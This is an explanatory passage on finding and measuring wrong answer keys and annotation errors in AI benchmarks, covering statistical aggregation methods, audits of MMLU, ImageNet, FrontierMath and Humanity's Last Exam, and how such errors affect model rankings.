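Majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. Weighting them by accuracy would be better, but to know how accurate they are, someone has to know the right labels already. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where the patient's true answer to a question was often unavailable. Their method estimates both at once:

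1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, estimate how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true type. One annotator may miss many flaws but raise few false alarms, and another may do the reverse.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

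Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For an item to which annotator *j* gave the label $\ell_j$,

$$P(\text{true label} = k \mid \text{all labels}) \;\propto\; p_k \prod_j e_j(k, \ell_j)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and $e_j(k, \ell_j)$ is the probability that annotator *j* gives that label when *k* is true. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

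Suppose that 10% of items are flawed, and that two of three reviewers flag an item. If all three have the error rates from the earlier example, the probability that an item is flawed and gets these verdicts is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0144, and the probability that it is sound and gets them is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The item is therefore flawed with probability 64%. Now suppose that the reviewer who passed it catches 95% of flaws and wrongly flags only 1% of sound items. The probability falls to 17%, so the model labels the item sound, whereas a majority vote would still label it flawed because it counts all reviewers equally.

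The model needs annotators who each label many items, with enough overlap to compare them. It also assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and a simplification of reality. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model also ignores that some items are harder than others.

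The independence assumption fails when annotators share blind spots. If most of them make the same mistake, the statistical model will tend to treat it as the correct answer and lower its accuracy estimate for the one person who got it right. Kohli tested the statistical model on the nine language models' MultiNLI labels, and it did slightly worse than majority vote, at 70.7% against 72.0%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires the correct answers, reached only 72.2%. Statistical methods can make good use of annotators who make different mistakes, but they can't recover an answer that no annotator gave.

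### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Many questions about language probably have no single true label, although the discussion so far has assumed that every item has one. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for differences that arise because an item is ambiguous, because people judge it differently, or because more than one answer is plausible. The term excludes differences caused by slips of attention. In one of Plank's examples, somebody asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which people can reasonably interpret as either yes or no.

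It is hard to distinguish variation from error using only the labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked four annotators to each label 500 MultiNLI items and write a sentence supporting every label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation.

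In one item, the premise said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis said that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators' first labels included entailment, neutral and contradiction. All of them later rejected entailment, including the person who had chosen it. The person who had chosen contradiction also withdrew that label, although two colleagues found the explanation for it reasonable. Only "neutral" remained, on the grounds that the premise gives no upper limit.

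Annotators rejected at least one of their own explanations on 188 of the 500 items. Of 878 distinct labels, 129 lost all support from the people who had given them. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per item, so by this test plenty of the disagreement was not error. The items came from a pool chosen for disagreement, and ordinary benchmark items would probably show both fewer errors and less genuine disagreement. The test can also misjudge labels, because an annotator may stubbornly defend a bad one or give up a good one when a colleague's wording is more confident.

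The argument for keeping every label is that a single answer key discards information and can penalise reasonable responses. If 60 of 100 people label an item neutral and 40 label it entailment, a model that answers "entailment" gets no credit under a majority key. Plank recommends releasing each annotator's labels and also scoring models against the whole distribution. One such score is cross-entropy, where lower is better. A model that puts 60% on neutral and 40% on entailment gets 0.67, and one that puts 99% on neutral and 1% on entailment gets 1.85, though both give the majority answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) extends the argument to datasets of people's preferences between model responses. It cites an analysis of two such datasets, where more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and less than a quarter of that disagreement was pure error. Forcing a single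 label onto the remaining disagreements would hide real differences in what people value.

A test eventually has to mark a response right or wrong, and its makers can choose a rule and write it down. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys people's beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one stated standard. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.20. Another group applied detailed written criteria for hate speech, and kappa was 0.78. In a control group given only a short definition, kappa was 0.15, so telling people to follow a standard was not enough, and they also needed to know how it applied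 to difficult cases.

Both positions seem right for different benchmarks. When reviewers disagree about the answer to a mathematics problem, they have found a mistake or an ambiguity, which should be fixed rather than reported as a 60–40 split. When they disagree about whether a comment is toxic, the split may be the most accurate answer available. Röttger and colleagues think a representative distribution takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, which makes it expensive to measure. A written standard is cheaper and lets critics see whose view the benchmark encodes, though high agreement under that standard shows only that people can follow it.

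### When the written rules are at fault

Disagreement can also come from the instructions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit for codebooks, the documents that tell annotators how to assign labels. The audit is meant for social scientists who use language models as annotators, but a benchmark's labelling guidelines serve the same purpose and can fail in the same ways.

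The audit starts by running a model on documents that already have human labels. Software finds the categories where the model and the human labels disagree most and shows which ones get mixed up. A researcher then reads five to ten documents behind each pattern and decides on the cause. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the codebook may be vague or contradictory, or the human label may be wrong or inconsistent. Sometimes the codebook has no principle that settles the case, and adding one would change what the codebook measures. The researcher rewrites only vague or contradictory wording and tests the new version on documents not used in the diagnosis.

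Tai and Li tried this on a codebook that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worst on "Other", which the codebook defined mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The entry for "Assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds, even without evidence that the killer had targeted the victim. Tai and Li gave "Other" positive conditions and required evidence of targeting for "Assassination". They measured the results on 1,045 new documents using the F1 score, which combines how many of a category's documents the model finds with how often it is right to use the label. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "Other" and from 0.73 to 0.77 for "Riot", whose entry they had not revised. The average over all twelve types barely changed.

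They did not rewrite the rules for another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model found fewer than half of the reports with that label, but the human labels were inconsistent. One report of police destroying militants' hideouts was labelled an attack on civilians, while a similar report about helicopter gunships was labelled an attack on armed groups. Rewriting the rules until the model matched those labels would have raised its score without improving anything.

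Their other codebook sorts politicians' statements about EU summits by who gets the credit or blame. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published text, as a model would, reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many hard cases in discussion without writing the answers down. Anyone who saw only the 0.78 would have thought the codebook was much clearer than it was.

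Wording that helps one model can hurt another. Tai and Li designed one revision around the errors of a second model, Gemma. It raised Gemma's F1 on shared-credit statements by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. They didn't have people apply the old and new versions, so it is unclear whether the revisions made the rules clearer to human annotators or only easier for a particular model to follow.

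## How are wrong answer keys found, and do they change the results?

The test portion of MMLU, the exam-question benchmark, has 14,042 questions. If three reviewers each spent ten minutes on every question, they would need about 7,000 hours of work in total. Auditors of large benchmarks therefore either check a sample thoroughly or use software to select questions for people to review.

### Reading every item in a sample

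For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and the team released the result as MMLU-Redux. For each question, the experts decided whether the wording and the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where they could, they also traced the question to its original source.

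Virology was the worst subject. Of its 100 questions, 57 were faulty, and roughly a third had a wrong key. Some faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, part of a long question had often ended up as option A, pushing out option D. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that did not appear in the text. The key to a logic question marked (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong.

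A careful reader can find faults that don't show up in the models' scores. For example, many MMLU questions on law and accounting rely on American rules without specifying the country. A model that also assumes American rules will agree with the key, so a reviewer who checks only the models' mistakes would miss the problem.

The experts made mistakes too, and they didn't always agree on whether a question was faulty. In five of the worst subjects, Cohen's kappa between annotators ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 100 of the same mathematics questions and disagreed with MMLU-Redux on one, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

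Gema and colleagues also tested whether 2024 models could find faulty questions as the experts had. Claude 3 Opus, with passages retrieved from the web, caught about 84% of them. But its F1 score was only 28 out of 100, so most of the questions it flagged must have been sound.

### Confident learning

A cheaper method is available when every item gets a label from one fixed list, such as the names of animals. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. The method, called confident learning, uses an ordinary classifier to find labels that are probably wrong:

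1. Train a classifier so that its prediction for each item comes from a version that never saw that item's label. For every item, the classifier gives a probability for each possible label.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it over all the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an item as probably belonging to a label if its probability for that label reaches the threshold. If several labels qualify, take the most probable.
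4. Tabulate the given labels against the probable true ones, and rescale the counts to match how often each given label occurs. The share of items where the two differ is the estimated error rate, ρ.
5. In a dataset of *n* items, flag the ρ × *n* items for which the given label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

Separate thresholds for each label matter because a classifier gives higher probabilities for some labels than for others. Suppose it gives "dog" an average probability of 0.90 on images labelled "dog", and "coyote" an average of 0.60 on images labelled "coyote". An image labelled "dog" that gets 0.65 for "coyote" counts as a suspected coyote, but an image labelled "coyote" that gets 0.65 for "dog" doesn't count as a suspected dog, because 0.65 is well below the average for images labelled "dog".

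Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits (MNIST) to 10.12% for quick sketches (QuickDraw). In ImageNet, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed 2,916.

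Many false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as an aeroplane seen from inside its cockpit. The algorithm also misses any wrong label to which the classifier assigns a high probability.

### Strong models against the key

Confident learning doesn't suit most question-and-answer benchmarks, because option B means something different in every question. Researchers can instead give the questions to several strong models and review the questions where the models' answers differ from the key.

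Vendrow and colleagues checked fifteen older benchmarks for errors, using random subsets of the larger ones. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected the wrong keys, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One arithmetic question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but its answer key was 2. Another mentioned ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. Out of 300 questions from GSM8K, they removed 26 and corrected the key of one. They call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks, meaning that a perfect model should score 100%.

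EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 in which Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. They questioned a key only when all twelve models agreed on a different answer, a much stricter rule than questioning it whenever one model disagrees. This happened on 69 questions.

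The key was wrong in all 63 of the cases that Yue and Vance could settle. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of these, and the other 29 were new. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

One wrong key was for a question about an American buying an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both US net exports and GDP would fall. All twelve models gave the correct answer, that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. GDP counts only what a country produces, so the purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount.

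Yue and Vance's strict rule is reliable when it flags a question, but it misses most errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison, and the twelve models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of those. The rule would have missed the other 51, or 60%. The two efforts together found at least 114 wrong keys, about 2.1% of the questions.

The platinum method has a similar but smaller blind spot. Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower bounds because they did not review questions on which every model agreed with the key. All the models might answer an ambiguous question according to its author's interpretation, or make the same mistake as the author.

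Unanimous disagreement with the key is also weaker evidence of an error when there are few models or the questions are harder. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that three models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a test of image understanding. The paper treats these only as candidates for correction, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When two models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three questions from GPQA Diamond. Independent evidence supported the view that the key to one was wrong, another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

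Some of these false alarms come from habits the models share. In a chemistry problem from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, but the key gave it per gram.

Wrong keys can also be found by checking whether models choose the same alternative answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) ran 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and all of them missed the same 160 questions. The key was right for most of these. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

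### Statistics from educational testing

Exam boards have long looked for bad questions in the pattern of who answers them correctly. If a test measures one ability, people who do well overall should also do better on each question. A question that weak students answer correctly more often than strong ones is suspicious. With language models in place of students, it might look like this:

| Model's total score | Sound item | Item with a wrong key |
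|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wrong | Right |
| 60% | Wrong | Right |
| 70% | Right | Wrong |
| 80% | Right | Wrong |
| 90% | Right | Wrong |

The two weakest models are marked correct on the second item because they choose the same wrong option as the key's author. If answers that match the key score 1 and all others score 0, the correlation between item score and total score is +0.87 for the correctly keyed item and −0.87 for the miskeyed one.

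Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give this idea a mathematical basis. Benchmark makers usually report a single total score, which makes sense only if the total contains everything the test reveals about a model's ability. Given that assumption, and assuming that responses to different items are independent once ability is fixed, the chance that model *i* answers item *j* correctly must follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

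$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the item's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer rises with ability for every item, so success on any one item should be positively correlated with success on any other. An item whose average correlation with the others is negative violates this assumption.

Truong and colleagues scored the items of nine benchmarks in this way, using published responses from between 40 and 91 models. People then inspected the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker the Thai exam, and one of its original authors the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. Some factual questions had no specialist reviewer, and the team checked them against public sources such as Wikipedia. In the benchmark where the method worked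 best, 42 of the 50 items were faulty.

The statistics can also reveal a faulty scorer, which someone reading only the question and key would miss. One GSM8K question asked for a total in dollars, and the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In the Thai exam, the software that read the scanned pages mistook a Thai 7 for a similar-looking 3, which removed the correct option from a question about how many nouns a passage contained.

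The method needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten developers, because models with similar training data make similar mistakes. A benchmark that tests several unrelated skills can also produce negative correlations even when none of its items are faulty. An item that all models fail or all pass has no correlation with anything. The items with wrong keys that Yue and Vance found are of this kind, at least for the twelve models they ran, so the two methods complement each other.

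### From flagged items to an error rate

Yue and Vance found that at least 91% of the keys they flagged were wrong. Auditors flag items that look bad, so flagged items have a much higher error rate than the rest, and the 91% figure doesn't apply to MMLU as a whole. The unflagged items can still contain most of the errors.

Northcutt and colleagues checked this on ImageNet. Experts examined one flagged and one unflagged image from each class, where available, and spent about 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and in 16.0% of the unflagged ones. About 11% of all images were flagged, so the overall rate is roughly

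$$0.11 \times 0.414 + 0.89 \times 0.160 \approx 0.19$$

Northcutt and colleagues put the error rate closer to 20%, using the workers' count for the flagged images. Their first estimate, based only on confirmed flags, was about 6%. Under the higher estimate, roughly three quarters of the errors were in images that the algorithm had not flagged. Most of these errors were relatively mild, since the picture usually showed both the labelled object and another one from the list. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a label that was clearly wrong and a better one available.

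The simplest way to estimate a dataset's error rate is to check a random sample of items, whether or not they were flagged. Suppose experts read 400 random items and find 26 faulty ones. The best estimate is 6.5%, and a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from 4.5% to 9.4%. If they read 100 items and find no faults, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. These intervals account only for sampling error. If the experts overlook a third of the faults, the whole interval will be too low.

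MMLU-Redux is a random sample with the same number of questions from each MMLU subject. More than 9% of the questions the experts checked were faulty. Because some subjects have more questions than others, a fair estimate for the whole benchmark must give the larger ones more weight. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

An auditor who has already checked the flagged items can add a random sample of the rest, as Northcutt and colleagues did. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a similar design for medical exam questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. The 612 questions it checked included 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve tested models had answered correctly. The published counts imply that at most six of those 60 were faulty. Outside benchmarking, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) checked company filings in which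 four models agreed that a certain kind of debt clause was absent, and found such a clause in about 5% of them.

### Do rankings survive the errors?

When people began to publicise MMLU's errors in 2023, some researchers were unimpressed. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *broken benchmark mmlu* replied, "Almost all datasets have label noise." The usual defence of imperfect benchmarks is that they exist to compare models, and that errors affecting all models equally don't change the ranking.

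The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has developed this defence most fully. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that scores are often wrong as absolute measurements, but that the rankings of models are much more dependable. On this view, the rankings are what researchers have learned from benchmarks and what has driven progress.

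The best-known evidence comes from 2019, when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected ImageNet labels, the ranking of 34 models also stayed largely the same.

There is also a statistical argument for tolerating some errors. Suppose a team can afford either 1,000 items with perfect keys or 2,000 items with a random 10% of the marks reversed. The errors shrink the gap between two models to 80% of its true size, but doubling the number of items shrinks the random variation to about 71%. The larger test is therefore slightly better at finding which model is stronger, despite its errors.

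Label errors can change how models rank if the errors aren't random. On the ImageNet images whose labels people had corrected, Northcutt and colleagues found that the order of the models nearly reversed. NASNet, the best of the 34 by the original labels, was 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. They suggest that large models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. These images made up only 2.9% of the test set used for this comparison, too few to change the overall ranking. If they had made up 9%, ResNet-18 would have ranked above the larger ResNet-50.

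Part of this reversal may come from the correction method. People confirmed alternative labels that came from a ResNet-50 classifier, which may have favoured similar models. ResNet-50 itself was among the models that gained most, and in a second dataset, where the classifier was a VGG model, a small VGG model did unexpectedly well.

How far errors can change a ranking depends on the size of the gaps. Let Δ be one model's lead over another, *e* the share of items that are faulty, and δ the first model's lead on the faulty items alone. If an auditor removes the faulty items, the new lead is

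$$\frac{\Delta - e\,\delta}{1 - e}$$

Removing faulty questions can reverse the order of two models only if the original lead is smaller than the share of questions that are faulty, because one model can't outscore the other by more than 100 points on those questions. An estimated 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, so removing them can't overturn a ten-point lead. It can overturn a two-point lead, but only if the leading model scored at least 31 points higher than its rival on the faulty questions. If the auditor corrects the keys instead, the limit doubles, because the leading model can lose marks on those questions while its rival gains them.

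In some audits, the faulty items favour one model far less. *From Small to Large* removed 125 faulty questions, which raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The order of the twelve models changed only where two had been tied. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* dropped 140 flagged questions, and the average gap between the two methods it compared grew from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

When a benchmark has very few errors, even small differences between models' scores can be meaningful. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) takes questions from Taiwanese exams, whose official keys agree 99.91% of the time across years. It treats the remaining 0.09% as a minimum error rate and warns against interpreting score differences smaller than that. The true error rate could be higher, since a wrong key repeated every year would count as agreement.

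Rankings are least reliable when the best models have similar scores near the top of the scale. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second on GSM8K after revision. Formatting may have contributed. About 30 of the first 100 questions they examined were invalid, and over 90% of those had scoring problems like the rejected "$7.00". Such scoring favours models that happen to use the expected format.

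Errors can also favour models that have memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models sometimes matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suspect that the models had seen these questions, with their wrong keys, during training.

Some reported changes in model rankings are less impressive than they look. In Gema and colleagues' most striking example, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology after they removed the faulty questions. But the first ranking included more than 50 models and the second only ten. With 57 of the 100 questions removed, first and fifth place differed by one question. Gema and colleagues also report that GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if about 84% of the questions were faulty, so the most likely cause is a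 problem in recording or scoring the answers.

Removing any large group of questions will reorder models that are nearly tied, so a fair test compares removing faulty questions with removing questions at random. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for questions that break the rules teachers follow when writing multiple-choice tests, and found that rankings changed by more than chance would explain. This is better evidence than a change in rankings alone that faults in a benchmark can favour particular models.

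Even a stable ranking doesn't show how good a model is, and corrections have both raised and lowered that estimate. Low scores on physics benchmarks had suggested that leading models still struggled with advanced physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review the questions, reference solutions and responses. They traced most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong to faults in the benchmark or its grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark. Some of the rise may come from excluding flawed questions that the experts couldn't repair. Sous concludes that the models are close to the top of what these tests can measure.

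Vendrow and colleagues found that errors in the answer key accounted for more than half of models' mistakes on most of the fifteen easier benchmarks they studied. Developers had stopped using benchmarks such as GSM8K once models scored about 95%, because they assumed that most of the remaining mistakes were of this kind. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, cleaning the benchmark reduced the average model's mistakes from 18.8 to 4.3. But the average model still made 5.2 mistakes on the cleaned GSM8K questions, down from 10.1, and on Winograd WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, cleaning removed only a tenth of the mistakes.

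Some of the remaining mistakes had a pattern. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737, and then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems like it and found that the model made the same rounding mistake 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number.

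## Why did exams written and reviewed by experts still contain so many errors?

MMLU's errors have an obvious source, since students copied its questions from the web. The errors in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are harder to explain. Specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them, yet auditors have found a much larger share of faulty questions in both exams than the 6.49% estimated for MMLU.

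### FrontierMath, from 1 in 20 to 42%

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped build it (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Every problem had to be new, and its answer had to be something a program could check, such as a matrix or a large number. The chance of guessing the answer correctly had to be below 1%. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. No model tested at the time solved more than 2% of the problems.

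Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. They were supposed to check that it was correct, look for ambiguities and judge its difficulty. Epoch AI also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues called this comparable to ImageNet's error rate, and planned to expand both the reviews and the bounties for reporting errors.

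That estimate stood for eighteen months, until 11 May 2026, when Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. After a human review, it released version 2 on 12 June, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final count. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

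| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Most of the faulty problems were repairable, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A slip in a published proof is often harmless, because someone can fix the step and the theorem still holds. Small errors are critical in FrontierMath because each answer key is just the final number. If each solution takes 100 steps, and each step has a 0.5% chance of a slip that changes that number, about 39% of the keys will be wrong.

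Chance alone can't explain why the estimated error rate rose from 5% to 42%. Suppose the second reviewers checked only 20 problems and found one error. If 42% of problems were faulty, the chance of finding at most one in 20 would be about 1 in 3,500. Epoch AI added problems after that sample, and the later ones may have been worse. But unless the early problems were far better than the rest, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the errors in the problems they checked.

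The first reviewers can't have caught most of the errors either, unless nearly every problem arrived faulty. If a share *e* of the submitted problems are faulty, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, then a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all submissions are faulty and get through. If 60% of the problems arrived faulty and 42% were still faulty after review, reviewers missed 70% of the errors.

Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board in version 2, which corrected the errors, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The record scores on the two versions belong to different models, so the gap between them reflects both better models and corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set a record on version 1 with 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4. When version 2 came out, Anthropic's Claude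 Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 needed no change. If every correct answer to the other 128 was marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored roughly 57% on version 1, and Fable 5 about 50%. Under the same assumption, Deep Think's 29% would correspond to about 51% on a corrected test if the faulty problems were no harder for it than the others. The models of 2024 solved less than 2%, so the errors can have lowered their scores by only about 1.5 percentage points. The early conclusion that FrontierMath was far beyond the models of the time was therefore right despite the errors.

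Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That score is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems. With the old answer keys, and under the same assumption as above, no model could have scored above 62%, and people might have mistaken that ceiling for the limit of the models' ability.

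FrontierMath's ownership also affected who could look for errors. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 holdout problems. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to make OpenAI's involvement public, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying, though the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

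The obvious worry is that one developer could prepare for the test in a way its competitors could not, which the holdout set partly addresses. The secrecy also limited auditing, because independent mathematicians could check only the handful of public samples. Humanity's Last Exam was public, and outsiders published a critical audit of it within six months.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

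Humanity's Last Exam is a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and nearly 1,000 people contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

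Before any reviewer saw a question, the submission system tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question that called for an exact short answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

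Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions from their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it clear and gradable. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Every question came with a worked solution, but reviewers were judging whether the question followed the guidelines, and nobody had to check the solution thoroughly. The reviewer instructions in the earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), allowed three to five minutes per question and excused reviewers from solving any that would take more than five. The *Nature* paper omits the time limit but confirms that reviewers were "not expected to verify the full accuracy" of the solutions.

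The organisers knew that this would let errors through, so they ran two audits. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions (300, according to the preprint). Auditors, authors and organisers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The team then searched the rest of the exam for similar faults, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding, and audited a fresh sample. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. After the release, Scale AI announced a bounty for people who reported major errors.

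### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 questions without images and used both the laboratory's own literature-searching agent and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

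The organisers responded by reviewing a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They attributed much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure to how an audit combines reviewers' verdicts. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, their own figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Some objections were resolved when there were several reviewers and the question's author could respond. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer.

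That criticism of the method is fair, and it probably means that 30% is too high. Their other two arguments are weaker. One is that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research, which is hard to confirm from published papers. Such answers may be right, but the same article describes the solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only its author can confirm is not easily verifiable. If the benchmark marks a model wrong for giving the answer that the literature supports, the lost mark is weak evidence about the model's ability. The other argument is that some questions require only the most plausible of the listed options, while reviewers looked for an answer that was correct regardless of the options. This applies only to multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam.

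The organisers' lower figure also depends on question authors' replies to their critics. These authors know their questions best but also have the most reason to defend them. Even by this lower estimate, 18% of the answers in these subjects were in dispute after the organisers had cleaned the exam. The organisers have since promised HLE-Rolling, a version they will update as people report problems.

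### What HLE-Verified changed

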